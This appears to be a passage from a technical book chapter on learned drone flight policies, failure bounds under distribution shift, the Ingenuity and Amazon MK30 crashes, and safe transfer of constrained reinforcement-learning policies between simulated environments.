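The drones in the last section checked each plan against the obstacles they had sensed. A neural network can replace most of that planning and checking. It takes in a depth image, in which every pixel holds a distance, and directly outputs a motion. The designer trains it beforehand on many simulated scenes, and it stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. All the trial and error happens in the simulator, where crashes do no damage. The weights no longer change when the drone flies among real trees, so it doesn't explore or learn there.

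### Imitating an expert that has the whole map

Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, trained a flight policy in simulation and flew it through real forests at up to 10 m/s. Their network learned by imitating an expert, not by reinforcement learning. The expert was a slow planning program that had a complete map of the simulated scene and the drone's exact state, information that no real drone has. For each situation, it sampled 50,000 possible paths for the next second, scored them by their distance from obstacles and their closeness to a safe route, and kept the three best. The network learned to predict those paths from a noisy depth image, the drone's speed and tilt, and the direction of the goal.

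The policy learned three paths because a drone can often pass a tree on either side, and averaging the two routes would lead it into the trunk.

A network trained only on the expert's own route would not learn to recover from its mistakes, so Loquercio and colleagues let the network fly during training while the expert supplied the right paths from wherever the drone ended up. At first a conventional controller kept the simulated drone on the safe route, and they gradually let the network stray further from it.

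The researchers flew the drone 31 times in forests and on snowy mountain terrain. It never crashed at 3 or 5 m/s. At 7 m/s it succeeded in 8 of 10 flights, and both failures happened because the drone was turning so fast that obstacles came into view late. At 10 m/s the success rate was 60%. Most of those failures occurred near openings less than a metre wide, where one wrong action could cause a crash. Air resistance, falling battery voltage and motion blur also made real flight differ more from the simulation at that speed. Even in simulation, the expert, which had a perfect map, often found no safe path at 10 m/s.

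### What the training scenes teach

Loquercio and colleagues generated 850 training scenes, none of them copied from a real place. Each contained either simulated trees or simple shapes such as cylinders and boxes, at random positions and in varying density. Researchers randomise scenes in this way in the hope that a policy which copes with enough artificial variety will also cope with a real wood.

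The procedure for generating training scenes is prior knowledge, because it specifies which places the designer considers possible. It resembles an uncertainty set, but its members do not influence training equally. A kind of scene that makes up half the training set affects the policy's weights far more than one that appears twice.

Training a policy without trees doesn't teach it to avoid them. Over an open field, nothing close ever appears in the depth image, so a policy that swerves when something close appears in the middle of the image takes the same actions and earns the same reward as one that flies straight on. Training can't favour the policy that swerves, however long it goes on. Loquercio and colleagues make this point about earlier acrobatic drones, whose policies work only in free space and are "essentially blind to obstacles".

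The same applies to less obvious features of a scene. For their experiments with narrow gaps, the researchers trained the network further on 100 scenes, each with a long wall that had a single opening. They used no real-world data, but they knew what kind of obstacle the drone would face and added it to the training.

The simulated images given to the network also have to resemble the real ones. Simulated and real woods look very different in colour images but much more alike in depth images. Loquercio and colleagues computed depth in the simulator from a pair of simulated cameras, much as the real sensor does, which reproduced the sensor's typical noise and gaps. When they trained on colour images instead, performance dropped significantly. In a simulated test with a single pole, replacing perfect depth images with noisy ones made no difference to their policy below 10 m/s. A conventional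 planner that had to see an obstacle two or three times before mapping it failed completely at 5 m/s and above.

One can also make the real images more like the simulated ones. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) describes a drone that filters its depth images into simplified shapes like those in its training. The drone flew in an outdoor forest even though the simulator had not been randomised to prepare it for real sensor noise.

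### Reinforcement learning in place of an expert

Loquercio and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might do better at high speed, since it needs no expert to find safe paths first. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy among simple shapes. It reached its goal in 86% of simulated runs and then completed 20 real flights, 589 m in total, without a collision. One flight went through dense undergrowth beneath trees at up to 3.8 m/s. Varying the strength of gravity during training taught the policy to correct for errors such as a 15% mismatch in thrust. The policy had difficulty turning back out of dead ends in maze-like places.

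A drone that crashed on 14% of its flights would still manage twenty in a row without a collision about one time in twenty.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) flew faster in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 simulated drones at once in 16 scenes with randomly placed trees and cylinders. Each drone earned reward for progress along the shortest route around the obstacles, because rewarding straight-line progress tends to trap a drone in front of a U-shaped obstacle. The researchers also penalized drones for approaching obstacles too quickly, using the barrier condition from the fan section with $h$ as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. The reward and the penalty both require a map, so they were used only in training.

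In flight they added a safety filter, which takes the nearest obstacle point in the depth image and makes the smallest change to the commanded acceleration that satisfies a similar barrier condition. The filter needs about 0.09 milliseconds per correction. Zhang and colleagues tested each addition in eight new simulated scenes, with 400 runs for every entry in this table of success rates:

| Version | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
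| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for straight-line progress | 51.75% | 35% | 21.25% | 0% |
| Reward for progress along the shortest route | 62.25% | 67.75% | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| The same, with the barrier penalty | 84.5% | 94% | 52.25% | 37.25% |
| The same, with the filter in flight | 88.75% | 100% | 75% | 47.5% |

The penalty helped a great deal at low speeds but slightly lowered the success rate at 7 and 9 m/s, where small errors in control matter more. Adding the filter raised the rate at 7 m/s by almost 23 percentage points, but more than half the runs at 9 m/s still failed. A filter like this can only react to obstacles that the camera has captured, and the drone must be able to produce the required acceleration. Zhang and colleagues think the failures at 3 m/s were different because slow drones were more likely to get stuck than to crash.

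On a real drone indoors, the policy succeeded in every flight through the two easier obstacle courses. In the two hardest, it succeeded in 9 and 8 of 10 flights at 7 m/s. In the forest, the drone averaged 7 m/s over more than 35 m, but this result is harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues give no success rate. They had also trained a separate policy for the forest, with fewer obstacles in the scenes and a higher speed limit. That was sensible, and it means some of the prior knowledge built into the policy came from people who had looked at the forest. For flight among real trees at 7 m/s, the 2021 figure of 8 out of 10 is still more informative.

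Other recent systems have similar limits. *PILOT* (2026) reports a drone that flew about 15 m through a wooded area with a policy trained by imitation, and cautions that its indoor flight demonstrates feasibility rather than a formal guarantee. The drone's camera has a range of about 7 m. *MAD* (2026) limits every method in its comparison to about 5 m of sight, and attributes a drop in performance to the camera's short range and narrow field of view. With the braking from the first section, a drone that always had to be able to stop within these ranges could fly no faster than 7.4 m/s with the 7 m range and 6.1 m/s with the 5 m range. Racing-style quadrotors brake harder, but beyond some speed every drone has to rely on finding a way around obstacles.

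### A bound on failure in new scenes

Success rates describe only the scenes tested. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) derives an upper limit on how often a policy will fail in new scenes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the theory comes from research on how well programs such as image classifiers handle new examples.

The method produces a probability distribution $P$ over policies instead of a single policy, and the drone draws one at random for each new environment. Before looking at the training scenes, the designer picks a starting distribution $P_0$, which the theory calls the prior. It can express a hunch about which policies will work, but the bound holds even if the hunch is bad. Let $C_S(P)$ be the average failure rate over $N$ training scenes and $C_{\mathcal D}(P)$ the expected failure rate over new scenes. With probability at least $1-\delta$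 over the choice of training scenes,

$$C_{\mathcal D}(P)\;\le\; C_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\!\big(2\sqrt N/\delta\big)}{2N}}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far training has moved the distribution over policies from its starting point, $P_0$. If $P_0$ gives 50 policies equal chances and training settles on one of them, KL is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. A large value means the designer has fitted the policy closely to the training scenes, so good results on those scenes are weaker evidence that it will do well in new ones.

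With 1,000 scenes, a KL of 10 and $\delta=0.01$, the logarithm is 8.75, so the added term is $\sqrt{18.75/2000}\approx 0.097$. A policy that fails in 5% of training scenes will fail in at most about 15% of new ones, on average. The added term would be 0.30 with 100 scenes and 0.03 with 10,000. Majumdar and colleagues use this formula for training but calculate their final figures with a tighter version, which gives 10.4% in this example.

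They first tried the method on a simulated ground vehicle that had to steer between 20 to 40 cylinders at 2.5 m/s. It chose among 50 simple policies that turn away from whatever is close. Because the researchers could generate as many scenes as they liked, they could compare the bound with the real failure rate in 100,000 new ones:

| Training scenes | Guaranteed failure rate, at most | Estimated true failure rate |
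| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More scenes hardly improved the policy, but they brought the guarantee much closer to the truth.

Majumdar and colleagues then used a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone that combines four rotors with wings. It flew for five seconds at 2 m/s between large cylinders in a netted area. After the policy was trained on 1,000 simulated scenes, the bound guaranteed success in at least 88.6% of new simulated scenes, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. The drone had no obstacle sensor. A motion capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer on the ground calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The researchers had based the simulator on measurements of how the Swing responds to commands. The theorem covers the simulated drone, and the real flights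 mainly tested how well the simulator matched the real one. Twenty flights are too few to show whether the real drone's true success rate is 88.6%, since 18 successes are compatible with any rate from about 68% to 99%.

A useful bound is harder to get for a neural network because training can move thousands of weights far from $P_0$, which makes the KL large. Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, got round this by using some of their scenes to find a good $P_0$ and the rest to compute the bound, which stays valid because $P_0$ doesn't depend on the scenes used to compute it. They also let the network choose only among ready-made manoeuvres. In simulation, the guaranteed success rates were between 75% and 80% for a drone with a depth camera among obstacles and a four-legged robot on rough ground.

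These are strong results for a theory that requires so few assumptions about the robot. They are still far from safe exploration, since a drone that meets a 15% bound may crash 15 times in 100 flights.

### When the new scenes differ from the old

The bound requires the new environments to come from the same probability distribution as the training scenes, but nobody has to know what that distribution is.

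Suppose that 99% of the training scenes are open fields and 1% are woods, and that a policy never crashes in a field but always crashes in a wood. Its average failure rate is 1%, so 11% is a correct upper bound on the failure rate for this mixture of scenes. If the owner then flies the drone only in woods, it crashes every time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to the original mixture.

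Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to a changed distribution $\mathcal D'$, if the designer can limit its distance from the old one, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal D'\,\|\,\mathcal D)\le\mathcal B$. They tested this by increasing the average obstacle radius by 0.11 m, which corresponds to $\mathcal B=0.0819$. With 5,000 training scenes, the bound on the failure rate was 19.7%, compared with 7.0% for unchanged obstacles. The true failure rate among the larger obstacles was about 8.2%. Even a mild change therefore makes the guarantee much weaker, although the policy still performed well in this test.

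The move from field to wood is a much larger change. In the example where woods make up 1% of the training set, the divergence is $\ln 100\approx 4.6$, more than fifty times the value in the test, and the extended bound can no longer rule out that every flight fails. If the training set had contained no woods, the divergence would be infinite. The designer also has to choose $\mathcal B$ before the drone reaches the wood, which is the same problem as choosing a bound on the wind.

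When Zhang and colleagues ran an earlier policy, NavRL, in their cluttered test scenes, it succeeded in 43% of runs at 3 m/s and 5% at 5 m/s. They attribute the failures to the more regular scenes NavRL was trained on and to the way it represents fixed obstacles. This explanation is plausible, but they developed a competing method and did not retrain NavRL on cluttered scenes to check it.

They had trained their own policy only among fixed obstacles, but they also tested it among moving ones. It succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated runs and in all 10 real flights past an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s. Most of the failures happened when an obstacle approached from outside the camera's view. Better training scenes would probably not have prevented all of these.

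### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction can also attach a guarantee to a learned model, and it seems at first to need no such condition. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies it to systems with unknown dynamics, without assuming anything about how smooth or predictable those dynamics are.

In the basic version, a designer trains a model, runs it on $n$ fresh examples and sorts its errors from smallest to largest. The limit $\hat q$ is the error at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and the error on the next example stays within $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 test flights and $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.3 m, the drone will stay within 0.3 m of its predicted path on the next flight with at least 95% probability.

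Ma and colleagues combine such limits with reachability analysis. They learn a model of the motion, calculate which states the system could reach within the error limits over a chosen number of steps, and check that all of them are safe. Because errors within a single flight depend on each other, the researchers score each trajectory as a whole. They then train the policy both to earn reward and to extend the time for which the safety check succeeds. They tested the approach on seven control tasks, including a group with drones.

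The counting argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the old errors and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. This assumption is slightly weaker than requiring independent examples from one distribution, but a change of environment still breaks it. Suppose that stronger gusts add 0.2 m to every error in the example. The drone then stays within 0.3 m only on flights where its error in the old conditions would have been at most 0.1 m. If 40 of the 99 test flights were that accurate, the real probability of staying within 0.3 m is about 40% instead of 95%.

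The safety guarantee of Ma and colleagues also applies only if the distribution of starting states and the dynamics stay fixed, though both may be unknown. "Unknown environments" in their title therefore means environments that nobody has modelled, not environments that differ from those in the data.

### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

None of these guarantees holds after a large enough change in the environment, so the drone needs a way to detect such changes. The guarantees can help, because if a drone behaves worse than its bound allows, the environment has probably changed.

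Suppose the bound limits the failure rate to 15%, and the designer raises an alarm when at least 4 of 10 flights fail. (The PAC-Bayes bound works for any cost between 0 and 1, so the designer can treat passing within half a metre of an obstacle as a failure, both in training and when counting failed flights.) In familiar places, this alarm goes off by mistake at most 5% of the time. But if the failure rate in the new place is 40%, the alarm will miss the change 38% of the time. Requiring 5 failures reduces false alarms to at most 1% but increases missed changes to 63%. More flights would improve both figures, but the drone would have to make them in a place that may be dangerous.

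A faster check uses the sensor data instead of the outcome. The designer can score each depth image by how unusual it is compared with the training images, and set the alarm threshold with the conformal rule. In familiar conditions, a new image then exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. The network of Loquercio and colleagues processed about 24 images per second on board, so with $\alpha=0.05$ the drone could get more than one false alarm a second. To limit false alarms to one in ten minutes, $\alpha$ would have to be about 1 in 14,400, and the designer would need at least 14,399 representative calibration images to set a threshold at all. A smaller $\alpha$ also raises the threshold, so more unfamiliar images pass. How many pass depends on the new environment, and the calibration images contain no information about it.

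An alarm must also come early enough for the fallback policy to work. With a camera that sees 7 m ahead and the braking deceleration from the first section, a drone flying at 7 m/s has only 0.7 m, or a tenth of a second, to spare.

Some changes, such as wind, do not appear in depth images, so a drone trained in calm air may get a low score as it flies towards a familiar-looking tree and still drift into the trunk. The confidence check from the fan experiment could detect the wind but not an unfamiliar kind of tree, so a drone that moves from a field to a wood needs both that check and the image-based score.

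## Two aircraft whose built-in assumptions stopped holding

Prior knowledge can also go out of date in aircraft that don't learn as they fly. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity and Amazon's delivery drones flew regularly outside the laboratory, and both crashed after an assumption their engineers had relied on stopped holding. These cases concern engineered navigation, not reinforcement learning. Amazon uses machine learning to recognise objects in camera images, but nothing in the public record suggests that its drones learned to fly by trial and error.

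### Flat ground on Mars

Ingenuity first flew on Mars in April 2021. Signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, so nobody could steer it in flight. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) explains that the helicopter estimated its position and speed by adding up measurements from its motion sensors. Small errors accumulate, so the software corrected the estimate with an altimeter and a camera that pointed straight down. The software tracked features on the ground from one image to the next to work out how the helicopter had moved.

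The designers simplified this task by having the software assume that all features lay on flat ground. According to NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors*, this meant the software did not have to work out differences in terrain height. The assumption was reasonable for a demonstration of up to five flights at a carefully chosen site. But Ingenuity did so well that NASA kept flying it, over rougher terrain.

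As an illustration, suppose the ground is 10 m below the helicopter on its right and 12 m below on its left. As the helicopter flies straight ahead, features on the right cross the image 20% faster than those on the left. Over flat ground, that difference would mean the helicopter was turning. The software therefore calculates a turn that isn't happening, and the helicopter veers off course as it corrects for it.

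The team knew about this problem before Flight 9 in July 2021, a 625 m shortcut across a region of sandy ripples called Séítah. On earlier flights, they had avoided flying over a crater. In NASA's *We're Going Big for Flight 9*, the chief pilot, Håvard Grip, and the chief engineer, Bob Balaram, predicted that the helicopter's altitude would vary by a few metres, which was harmless at its flying height. They were more worried about its heading, because an early error could make it miss the landing site by tens of metres.

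They simulated the flight in detail, slowed the helicopter where it dipped into an eroded crater, and adjusted the navigation settings. They also chose a landing area with a radius of 50 m, much larger than before. Ingenuity landed 47 m from the centre. A constant heading error of 4.3° over the whole route would be enough to cause a miss that large.

Ingenuity probably could not have detected the slopes from its images alone, because its software attributed the movement of features to the helicopter's own motion. The engineers knew which assumption was wrong and had some idea of how large the resulting errors would be, so they could allow for those errors even though they could not remove the assumption for that flight.

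The helicopter's team corrected the problem in November 2022. NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* describes a software update that gave the helicopter elevation maps of the area, so that it could distinguish changes in the terrain from its own movement. The update also let it pick the safest landing spot in view. The team tested the update on an 18-second hop and expected to use smaller landing areas from then on.

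### Sand with nothing to track

The designers had also assumed that the ground would have texture, such as pebbles, for the camera to track. An elevation map shows how high a stretch of sand is, but it doesn't supply that texture.

On Flight 70, in December 2023, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had ever flown over, according to *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the helicopter. Travis Brown, Ingenuity's chief engineer at the end of the mission, later said at a briefing that the navigation system had started having trouble on this flight, though no more than on some earlier ones, SpaceNews reported.

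Flight 71 made an emergency landing after 71 m of a planned 358 m (Digital Trends, 2024). The helicopter touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times what its designers had allowed for, but it appeared undamaged. The team then planned a short vertical hop, partly to find out exactly where it had landed.

That hop, on 18 January 2024, was the last flight. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reconstructs it from the data sent back. The helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered, and began its descent after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. At 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

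JPL thinks the helicopter most likely landed on the slope of a sand ripple while moving fast sideways, and that the impact tipped it so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped. Grip told CBS News that the slope was probably the steepest the helicopter had landed on, and that the blades had not touched the ground. The investigators could not establish every detail. Blade fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 may have contributed, in which case the blades could have broken just before touchdown.

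This was a failure of sensing, like the drone's in poor light in the first section. The helicopter could still fly as before, but it could not measure its sideways speed well enough to land safely.

The software could detect the problem, because a program that tracks features can check whether it has enough of them. It could also act on navigation trouble, as the emergency landing on Flight 71 shows. But its fallback was to land, and landing required the missing measurement.

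An earlier fallback had worked because it was needed only briefly. The designers had programmed Ingenuity to stop using its camera just before touchdown, in case the rotors stirred up dust. According to IEEE Spectrum, this is why the helicopter landed safely on Flight 6 after its visual navigation went wrong.

On Flight 72, the helicopter had to rely on its motion sensors alone for about 12 seconds. If its tilt estimate were off by 1°, then in Mars's gravity of 3.7 m/s² its estimate of sideways acceleration would be off by about 0.065 m/s². The resulting speed error would be 0.065 m/s after one second and 0.78 m/s after 12 seconds, more than the 0.5 m/s the designers allowed for at landing. The real error is unknown, but the example shows why motion sensors alone can handle the last moments of a landing but not a whole descent.

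Climbing might have brought more features into view, but the helicopter would still have had to descend over the same sand. A better fallback would have been a sensor that measures speed without tracking landmarks, such as a Doppler radar, though this would have been hard to fit on an aircraft weighing less than 2 kg. By Flight 72, the team could be certain of avoiding a crash only by not taking off. They could have routed earlier flights around the sand, much as they had once avoided craters, but the helicopter would have explored less.

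The investigators recommended navigation that can cope with nearly featureless terrain. Work on a successor had meanwhile focused on the other assumption. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes navigation for a proposed larger helicopter that could explore cliffs and craters in areas where the ground height varies by up to 8,000 m. The method still relies on a camera, so smooth sand would presumably remain difficult for it.

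### A crane between two scans

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones, each weighing over 36 kg, hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The crane stood about 2 km from where they took off. The air was calm and visibility was good. Nobody was hurt, though a battery caught fire.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aircraft accidents, has established the sequence of events. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, reproduces the agency's record for the first drone, and a separate entry on the site covers the second.

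| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from a rooftop and find no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers put up the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's flight data end, about 46 m west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends, about 49 m east of the crane |

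The crews normally scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The planned route was about 61 m above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 60 m and that the impacts occurred at 46 to 50 m, somewhat lower than the last altitude in the first drone's data. The record contains no explanation for the difference.

Nothing in the record indicates that either drone had information about the crane before takeoff. In documents about other cities, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, says Amazon's software sets each MK30's path before departure. The failed assumption was that an area found clear in the morning would stay clear until the next scan. The crane changed the constraint set by putting an obstacle in the drones' planned route.

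It is harder to establish whether the drones should have detected the crane in flight. In a 2019 filing about an earlier model, quoted by Aviation Today (2019), Amazon said that its drone could detect both obstructions and other aircraft, and contrasted this with a "blind autonomous" design. Amazon has also written that its drones need to detect static objects such as chimneys on the way to a delivery, and that they do so by comparing several camera views. On another page, Amazon says its tests included putting up a crane, but not whether that test involved the MK30.

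Amazon's claims about the MK30 itself are narrower. It says that the drone's cameras help it avoid other aircraft in flight, and that its software can recognise obstacles, people and animals. A British Amazon page mentions avoiding obstacles such as clotheslines during the descent to a delivery. These claims don't establish whether the MK30 could reliably detect a crane's boom at cruising speed. The NTSB record does not discuss the sensors, so it is unknown whether they missed the crane, detected it too late, or were never meant to detect such an object during that part of the flight.

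Speed would have made detection harder. The first drone covered the distance in 99 seconds, so it must have averaged at least about 20 m/s. To stop from that speed, the drone in the first section would need to detect an obstacle 44 m away, and a crane's boom is a much smaller target than a building.

Amazon completed its own review within two days and said there had been no issue with the drones or their technology, according to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. This could be true if it means that everything worked as designed, but then the design did not protect the drones from a crane that went up after the morning scan.

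Deliveries in Arizona stopped on the Thursday after the collisions and resumed on the Friday (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). Amazon announced a procedural change, which DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions* describes as more thorough visual inspections of the landscape. The public record does not show how often these inspections now take place, or whether Amazon also changed the obstacle detection.

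Hourly scans from 06:58 would have found the crane by 08:58 at the latest, 51 minutes before the first impact. A crane could still go up between scans, since this one took no more than half an hour to put up. Flying higher would be another simple safeguard. A route above 91.6 m, the crane's maximum height, would have cleared it, though other cranes are taller.

The MK30 has a separate computer that monitors the main flight software. If it detects an anomaly, it can hand over to a backup controller and send the drone home. This protects against malfunctions, but when a drone correctly follows its route towards an undetected crane, there is no anomaly for the monitor to act on.

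The second collision would have been easier to prevent than the first. The NTSB's times show that the second drone left the delivery centre more than seven minutes after the first one's data ended. Early reports suggested that the drones had flown closer together, and in DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025), a police sergeant described them as flying "back to back". A rule that stops all departures when a drone fails to report, until someone finds out why, could have kept the second drone on the ground. The record does not show when Amazon learned that it had lost the first drone.

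### How often such failures happen

Ingenuity crashed once in 72 flights, but this 1.4% average combines flights over different terrain. Its engineers chose the early sites to suit its design. On its last three flights, over featureless sand, it had navigation trouble, made an emergency landing and then crashed. Three flights are too few to give a reliable crash rate for sand.

The investigation doesn't give the total number of MK30 flights needed to calculate a rate. Other accidents followed. DroneXL (2026) reports that one MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, and another hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) describes another Amazon drone that hit power lines and a garage near Detroit. These reports show that Tolleson was not the only collision with an obstacle,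 but they don't show that all the collisions had the same cause.

Accident reports also leave out the flights on which an assumption failed without consequences. A crane may have stood beside a delivery route many times without a drone hitting it, and onboard sensors may have prevented collisions that nobody reported. Estimating how often outdated knowledge causes a crash would require counting those flights too.

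The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association has nevertheless cited the Tolleson collisions as evidence that the FAA is moving too quickly on a rule to expand commercial drone flights. The collisions are a reason to ask, before the FAA approves such flights, how a drone would detect a new obstacle. They cannot show whether drones that passed a good test of obstacle detection would still crash too often.

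## Safe policies trained in one simulated environment and moved to another

The policies that flew drones through real forests learned entirely in a simulator. Simulator training is not enough for a robot that gets its task only on arrival, because it has to keep learning where accidents matter. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem safe transfer. The agent learns a safe, general policy in a low-stakes environment, then moves to a more complex, high-stakes one, where it must still satisfy the constraints. Most of the experiments below use small simulated robots that drive on a flat floor, not drones.

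### A guide and a student

Yang and colleagues train two policies, a guide and a student. The guide learns in the source environment, where it may violate the constraints without limit. It has no task there and receives costs but no rewards. The student learns the real task in the target environment, where the guide protects it and serves as an example to imitate. Because the guide is trained without a task, one guide can help many students.

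An agent that only has to avoid costs could learn to stand still. The researchers therefore reward the guide for the distance it covers at each step and for varying its actions. When they rewarded only varied actions, the guide stayed safe but explored little of its surroundings, and its student needed more practice to do the task well.

The student earns the task's reward $r_t$ plus a bonus for actions that the guide would probably have taken:

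$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\beta\,\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The weight $\beta$ rises while the student's estimated cost is over budget and falls once the cost is under budget. Suppose the guide would take one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. With $\beta=2$, the first action is worth about 7.8 more to the student. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this difference disappears and the student can take actions the guide would never take.

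The student needs time to learn to imitate the guide, so the guide also serves as a backup. The student controls each episode until the first unsafe step, after which the guide takes over until the episode ends.

The guide can wait for a violation before taking over because the constraint limits the expected total cost of an episode. Suppose the budget is 25, and from any situation the student can create, the guide keeps the expected cost to at most 25, including the step that triggered the takeover. The cost before that step was zero, so the whole episode meets the budget. Yang and colleagues train the guide to stay within budget even when it starts from a state that has already incurred a cost. However, the guide trains only on states it reaches in its own exploration, and a student may lead it to others.

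A guide policy that is safe in the source environment is provably safe in the target too, under three conditions. Both environments must offer the same actions, and the target's cost budget must be at least as large as the source's. There must also be a map from target states to source states that keeps everything relevant to safety. If two target states map to the same source state, every action must have the same expected cost in both, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. The theorem therefore assumes that the safety-relevant dynamics are the same in both environments. In the experiments, the only difference was that the target robot could also sense the goal. The map dropped that reading, so the guide's expected cost was the same in both environments.

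The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal while avoiding dangerous areas on the floor, called hazards, and objects called vases. The easiest environment had one hazard in a fixed place. The second had four hazards and four vases, and the hardest had eight hazards and one vase in new positions every episode. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the limits on unsafe steps per episode were 5, 8 and 25.

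On average over ten runs, the guided robot stayed within budget throughout training in all three environments. Only one competing method matched this, but it started with an expert policy already trained on the target task, and its student was unsafe without the expert. Agents that learned from scratch went over budget early on, and in the hardest environment they never became safe.

Starting the learner from a pretrained policy did not make learning safer, which fits García and Fernández's doubt that a good start is enough. Both of the guide's roles mattered. The student exceeded the budget early in training if it always controlled the robot. Keeping the guide in control throughout made the robot safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task.

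An earlier version of the paper, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), made the more modest claim that the method "almost completely prevents" violations. This may be the better description, since single episodes can exceed the budget even when the average stays within it.

### Disturbing the guide's actions

*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) keeps the guide and the student but allows the dynamics to change. The robot may be heavier or the friction lower in the target environment, and nobody knows this while the guide is training. The method prepares the guide by making its training harder in one of three ways.

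With random action noise, the robot carries out a blend of what the guide chose and a random action:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{guide}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.29, the robot gets a throttle of about 0.57 if the guide chooses full throttle (1) and the noise is −0.5.

With adversarial actions, a second policy replaces the random noise and learns to maximize the total cost. If the first policy chose full throttle, the second could choose full reverse, and the resulting throttle would be 0.42.

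The high-entropy method gives the guide a bonus of $\alpha\log(1/\pi(a\mid s))$, without changing its actions directly. The bonus is larger for actions the guide takes less often: $0.69\alpha$ for an action it takes half the time and $0.11\alpha$ for one it takes 90% of the time. The guide therefore learns several ways to deal with a situation and cannot rely on one precise manoeuvre.

Action noise resembles a change in dynamics because both change how the robot responds to the guide's commands. For example, at full throttle, a robot 1.5 times as heavy accelerates like the original at two-thirds throttle. A guide trained with noise that often weakens its commands should therefore leave more room around a hazard.

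The resemblance is only partial, though. Random noise with a mean of zero largely averages out over several steps, whereas a heavier robot responds too weakly every time. This robot can only steer and drive forwards or backwards, so no disturbance to its actions can imitate a push from the side. Zubia and colleagues chose to disturb the actions because this had consistently given the best results in their preliminary tests.

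Designers can also vary the simulator, for instance by giving the robot a different mass in each episode. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as more practical than provably safe ones but prone to unsafe behaviour, and proposes a more pessimistic version with guarantees.

### A theorem with an unknown radius

Zubia and colleagues prove that robustness in the source carries over to the target under three assumptions:

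- The source and target have the same actions.
- A map from target states to source states keeps everything about the target that affects cost, as in the earlier theorem. This time the source may have quite different dynamics.
- The possible target dynamics form a bounded set, so no two of them differ by more than some finite amount.

The target's budget must again be at least as large as the source's. Then there is a distance $\delta$ such that any policy that is safe in the source under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the original ones is also safe in the target under any of the possible dynamics.

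To prove this, let $\delta$ be the largest distance between the source dynamics and any possible target dynamics, after the map has translated the target dynamics into source states. Every possible target is then within $\delta$ of the source, so a policy that is safe for all dynamics within that distance is safe in every possible target.

Such a policy is hard to find, and the theorem does not guarantee that one exists. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that there may be none if $\delta$ is too large. One exists in each of their test environments because the robot can always take an action with zero cost. A drone flying through a wood in gusty wind may have no such action.

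Knowing that a set of dynamics is bounded does not help much. Total variation, a common measure of the distance between two dynamics, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It never exceeds 1, so every set of dynamics is bounded under this measure, including sets in which some dynamics leave no policy safe. The designer needs to know how large $\delta$ is, which depends on a target environment nobody has seen yet. A formula relating $\delta$ to the amount of noise $\alpha$ exists only in special cases, so the researchers tried different values of $\alpha$ and measured the results.

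### Sixty-four versions of one robot

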